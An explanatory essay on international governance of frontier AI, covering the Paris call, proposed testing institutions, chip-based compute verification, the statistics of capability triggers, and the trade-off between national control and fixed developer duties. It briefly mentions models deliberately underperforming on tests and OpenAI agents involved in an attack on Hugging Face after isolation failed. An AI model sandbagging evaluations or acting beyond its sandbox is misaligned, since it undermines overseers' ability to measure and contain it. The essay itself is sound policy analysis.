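Developers of advanced models promised that, whatever their models' test scores, they would tell the public about the models' capabilities, limits and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight.

Press reports give different numbers of companies because some count participants and others count signatories. Libnanews (2026) reports that seven companies took part in the meeting. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reproduces the Canadian prime minister's office's list of the ten that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed, as did four civil society organisations.

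Britain, Japan and the United States are not on the list, although the British and Japanese leaders and the US treasury secretary took part. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Google and Meta had not signed either, according to BetaKit. Some companies that signed, such as the video software maker Synthesia, do not compete at the frontier of general-purpose models.

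| | Call for Control | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Leaders from 20 countries and the Commission's president | 6 countries, 10 companies, 4 civil society bodies |
| Outside testing | Required before deployment, under companies' own protocols | Developers help independent experts evaluate their models |
| Publication of test results | No specific commitment | Non-sensitive results, in standard formats, in a public repository |
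| Capability thresholds | Would lead to a meeting of states, but none defined | None reported |
| New institution | UN members to explore one | Signatories to study a mechanism for cooperation |
| Sanctions | None | None announced |

The public repository could be the most useful of these commitments. A health ministry in a country without a testing institute could use it to compare results for several models in the same format. But much depends on who decides what is sensitive. The framework gives priority to weapons and cyberattacks, where developers and governments have the best reasons to withhold results, so the repository may contain less about these risks than about others. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show how much a company may want to remove. The signatories could reduce the problem by recording every test, including who ran it and on which version of the model, even when they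 withhold the result.

Libnanews notes that the communiqué sets no timetable and includes no sanctions for companies that break their promises. These omissions matter less within the EU, because the AI Act already imposes similar duties. Elsewhere, the Paris call relies on companies being willing to keep a public promise.

### Washington, Beijing and the G20

The United States and China, which signed neither statement, have started talking to each other about AI. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel can stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, without requiring them to agree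 on a test or show each other their models.

American policy gives little reason to expect more soon. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan aims to export American AI technology, strengthen export controls and counter Chinese influence in international bodies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. An institution that included both the United States and China would be another body in which they compete for influence.

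Chinese experts, at least, are open to common thresholds. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in 2026. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, and staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent contributed. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option of shutting a system down. It also calls on countries to coordinate their evaluations and check whether developers keep their safety commitments.

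These recommendations resemble the Call for Control, but they do not commit the Chinese government, and the report leaves out military uses of AI. The United States and China would find a common threshold hardest to accept for military uses, because each would be telling the other what its systems can do in a conflict.

The UK hopes to make progress through the G20, whose members include both countries. Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency, and repeated the offer of UK AISI's expertise at Macron's meeting. In October the UK and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security that could provide some of the groundwork. The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026) describes plans for compatible security standards, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, with sensitive reports shared through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia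 and New Zealand. This channel is suitable for secret material, but countries outside the alliance, such as Kenya and Singapore, could not use it.

Smaller countries have argued for their own interests. Barbados and the UN hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that countries other than the US and China have little say in how developers build and test AI.

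### Assessment, testing, certification and verification

People who call for an international institution may have very different jobs in mind. The institution could assess the evidence, test models, certify compliance with a standard, or verify that countries keep an agreement. These jobs need different staff and powers, and an institution can assess the evidence well without doing the other three.

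International cooperation is most advanced in shared assessment. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. Its experts review published research to give ministers in different countries a common account of the risks. The UN now has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released its first brief, on AI safety and loss of human control, on the day of the Call for Control. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel's second brief advised countries that they could benefit from AI without building frontier models, for example by adapting open-weight ones.

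A government has to test a newly released model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold; a review of research is not enough. The Network's joint exercises are the nearest thing to an international testing service, but they compared methods on older models, and the Network has no mandate to test a new model for all its members.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed that an international organisation certify countries rather than companies or models. The organisation would set minimum standards for oversight and check that each government wrote them into law and supervised its own developers. In international aviation, a UN agency similarly audits national authorities instead of inspecting every airline. Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to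 those countries.

This design is practical because the organisation would not need to see any company's model, and countries would have a reason to join because those outside would lose trade. But a certificate would show that a country has a working regulator, not that a particular model is safe. The trade penalty would also be hard to use against the two countries that matter most. The US federal government relies on a voluntary accord for frontier models, so it might well fail a strict standard, and few countries could easily refuse products that contain American AI.

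Ho and colleagues (2023) compared four possible bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to give more countries access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. The Call for Control would put much of this work into one institution. But spreading access can conflict with limiting dangerous capabilities, and an agency responsible for both would have to decide whether to share or contain a powerful model.

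Verification is the most demanding job because it has to work even when a country wants to cheat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency and an agreement, both modelled on nuclear governance. The International AI Agency would grow out of the national institutes. It would start by running evaluations, then develop safeguards through the AI summits, monitor countries' compliance, and eventually pilot data centre inspections. The Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would prevent countries without a certified regulatory system from importing the most advanced AI chips. Chip registers, random audits and features built into the hardware would help track the chips.

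Belfield proposes verifying computing power rather than ability because computing power is easier to monitor, and a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. One technique sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that answers too late may be in use for an undeclared training run. The inspector learns nothing about the content of the chip's work. The chip supply is also concentrated. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies.

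The scheme assumes that better models will continue to need far more computing. Belfield thought it possible, if trends continued, that a training run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. He admitted that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training broke the link between computing and capability. DeepSeek's R1, a strong model that probably stayed well below the EU's compute threshold, had already weakened that link by early 2025. The nuclear comparison also fails after training. If uranium is taken for a bomb, inspectors can look for what is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspecting data centres could therefore help detect large secret training runs but would do little about stolen or openly published weights.

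### What a capability trigger would need

Suppose states create the institution described in the Call for Control and agree to meet when a model can break into a defended network without human help. Five things would have to be in place for this to work. Versions of all five exist inside companies or single jurisdictions, but hardly any exist internationally.

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing internationally |
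|---|---|---|
| A defined ability | Company thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking; risk tiers that companies write under the EU's code | A definition that states have agreed |
| An agreed test | The Network's guidance on automated benchmarks; UK AISI's simulated networks | Guidance on agent tests, and an agreed task with a pass mark |
| Access to the model | Voluntary agreements; the EU's legal powers; free access to open-weight models | A right to test closed models from other countries before release |
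| A body that declares the result | Companies for their own thresholds; the European Commission for models it designates as posing systemic risk | Any body whose finding other governments accept |
| A prescribed response | Company safeguards; EU fines and restrictions | Any agreed action; the call proposes only a meeting |

The definition is probably the easiest to supply, since governments could start from the thresholds companies have published and remove the vague words. An agreed test is harder, because it has to be secret enough to stay out of training data, open enough for suspicious governments to trust it, and replaceable when models outgrow it. The agreement would also have to specify how to score cheating. That choice alone would have decided whether GPT-5.6 Sol fell under a hypothetical 40-hour rule.

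Chance affects the result too. Suppose the trigger is success in at least half the attempts on a simulated network, and an institute makes ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would still reach five successes about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fall short about 17% of the time. With 50 attempts, these error rates fall to about 10% and 6%.

The rule for declaring a result matters just as much. If three institutes each made ten attempts and any one of them could declare the threshold crossed, the 40% model would be wrongly declared over the threshold about 75% of the time, while the 60% model would almost never be missed. If two of the three had to agree, the false alarm rate would fall to about 31%, and the 60% model would be missed about 7% of the time. These figures assume that all attempts are independent and that the institutes are equally good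 at elicitation, which the joint exercises give reason to doubt. The right rule depends on the response. Any one institute should be able to call a meeting, since a false alarm would waste a few days of diplomats' time, but an export ban should require at least two institutes to agree.

The choice of who makes the declaration is also political. If it required a vote of governments, the country where the developer is based would have a strong incentive to block it. States could avoid this by letting the testing institutes make the declaration, while governments decide only how to respond.

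GPT-6 Astra shows how little time states would have to act before a release. OpenAI began releasing the model 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. UK AISI's report that Astra had solved its hardest simulated network came 89 days after the release began, so a trigger that waited for such a result would have convened states too late to influence the launch. A trigger based on OpenAI's announcement would have given them the 27 days, but only because OpenAI chose to make it public. An international trigger would therefore need rules requiring developers to report their own early warnings and then wait for an agreed period before release.

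### Common rules, national control and fixed duties

Supporters of common thresholds point out that a dangerous model can harm people in countries that had no part in building or approving it. The Paris signatories wrote that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". Competition is another reason for common thresholds, because a company or country that stops at a threshold alone may lose to one that continues. Anthropic gave this reason for weakening its own promise to pause. A shared threshold removes that disadvantage if the main competitors accept it. Guterres warned that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

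Some developers support common standards in principle. At the G7 summit in June, Sam Altman asked for an international forum that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Large companies would also gain from such standards, since running one set of tests costs less than running many.

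The case for national control rests on secrecy, competition and speed. A good test of hacking or biological weapons capabilities contains information attackers would want, and each additional government that sees it could leak it. Rivals can also learn from a positive result which abilities are now within reach. Fortune (2026) notes a widespread belief that a pause would give China an advantage. A single government can also act within days. In June the US ordered limits on foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company took them offline. Later, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials had assessed the model's capabilities.

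That was in effect a government-enforced capability trigger, the only kind that has so far held back a release from outside the company. But Fortune describes it as having few rules and little transparency. Anthropic said it did not believe the order was warranted, and outsiders could not judge who was right because there was no published threshold. National control also rests on what the Business Standard column *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* calls "fairly stringent assumptions": that Washington can analyse a model's dangers quickly enough, that companies will comply, and that nobody will leak or copy the technology. The last assumption looks weakest, because open-weight Chinese models have trailed closed ones in hacking ability by roughly four to seven months. Controls that delay the spread of a capability by half a year can still be worth having if defenders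 use the time.

Another approach is to place duties on every large developer, regardless of how its models score. Companies would have to secure their models, isolate their tests, report incidents, admit outside evaluators and protect whistleblowers. Most of the Paris call consists of such duties. They apply even when a model deliberately does badly in a test or the tester uses poor prompts. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's main failures were in isolating its agents and noticing what they had done. These duties address both failures, which no capability threshold would have prevented.

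Fixed duties still need a rule about whom they cover. Legislators have used training compute for this, with a limit of 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). More importantly, duties that are the same for every model give no extra protection against an exceptionally dangerous one. Governments should nevertheless begin with them, since they need no agreed test and most leading developers already do much of what they require. Countries could introduce them now and add thresholds as the tests improve. Many still have much to do even on these duties. The World Internet Conference's report examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

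These camps disagree partly about facts, including whether tests can detect a dangerous ability before release, whether inspectors could find a secret training run, and how much a rival would gain from another country's pause. Better evidence could narrow these disputes. For example, two countries that trust each other, such as the UK and Canada, could without risking their security let inspectors try to find an undeclared training run in each other's data centres, and publish how often the inspectors succeeded.

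Evidence would not settle every disagreement, because people who agree on the chance of a catastrophe can still disagree about how much delay to medicine or economic growth is worth accepting to reduce it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation after Macron's meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Macron agreed with American officials about the risk but not about what the United States owes its allies. In June he called it a "good thing" that they recognised the danger of frontier models, and in the same remarks called their limits on foreign access "strictly nationalist".
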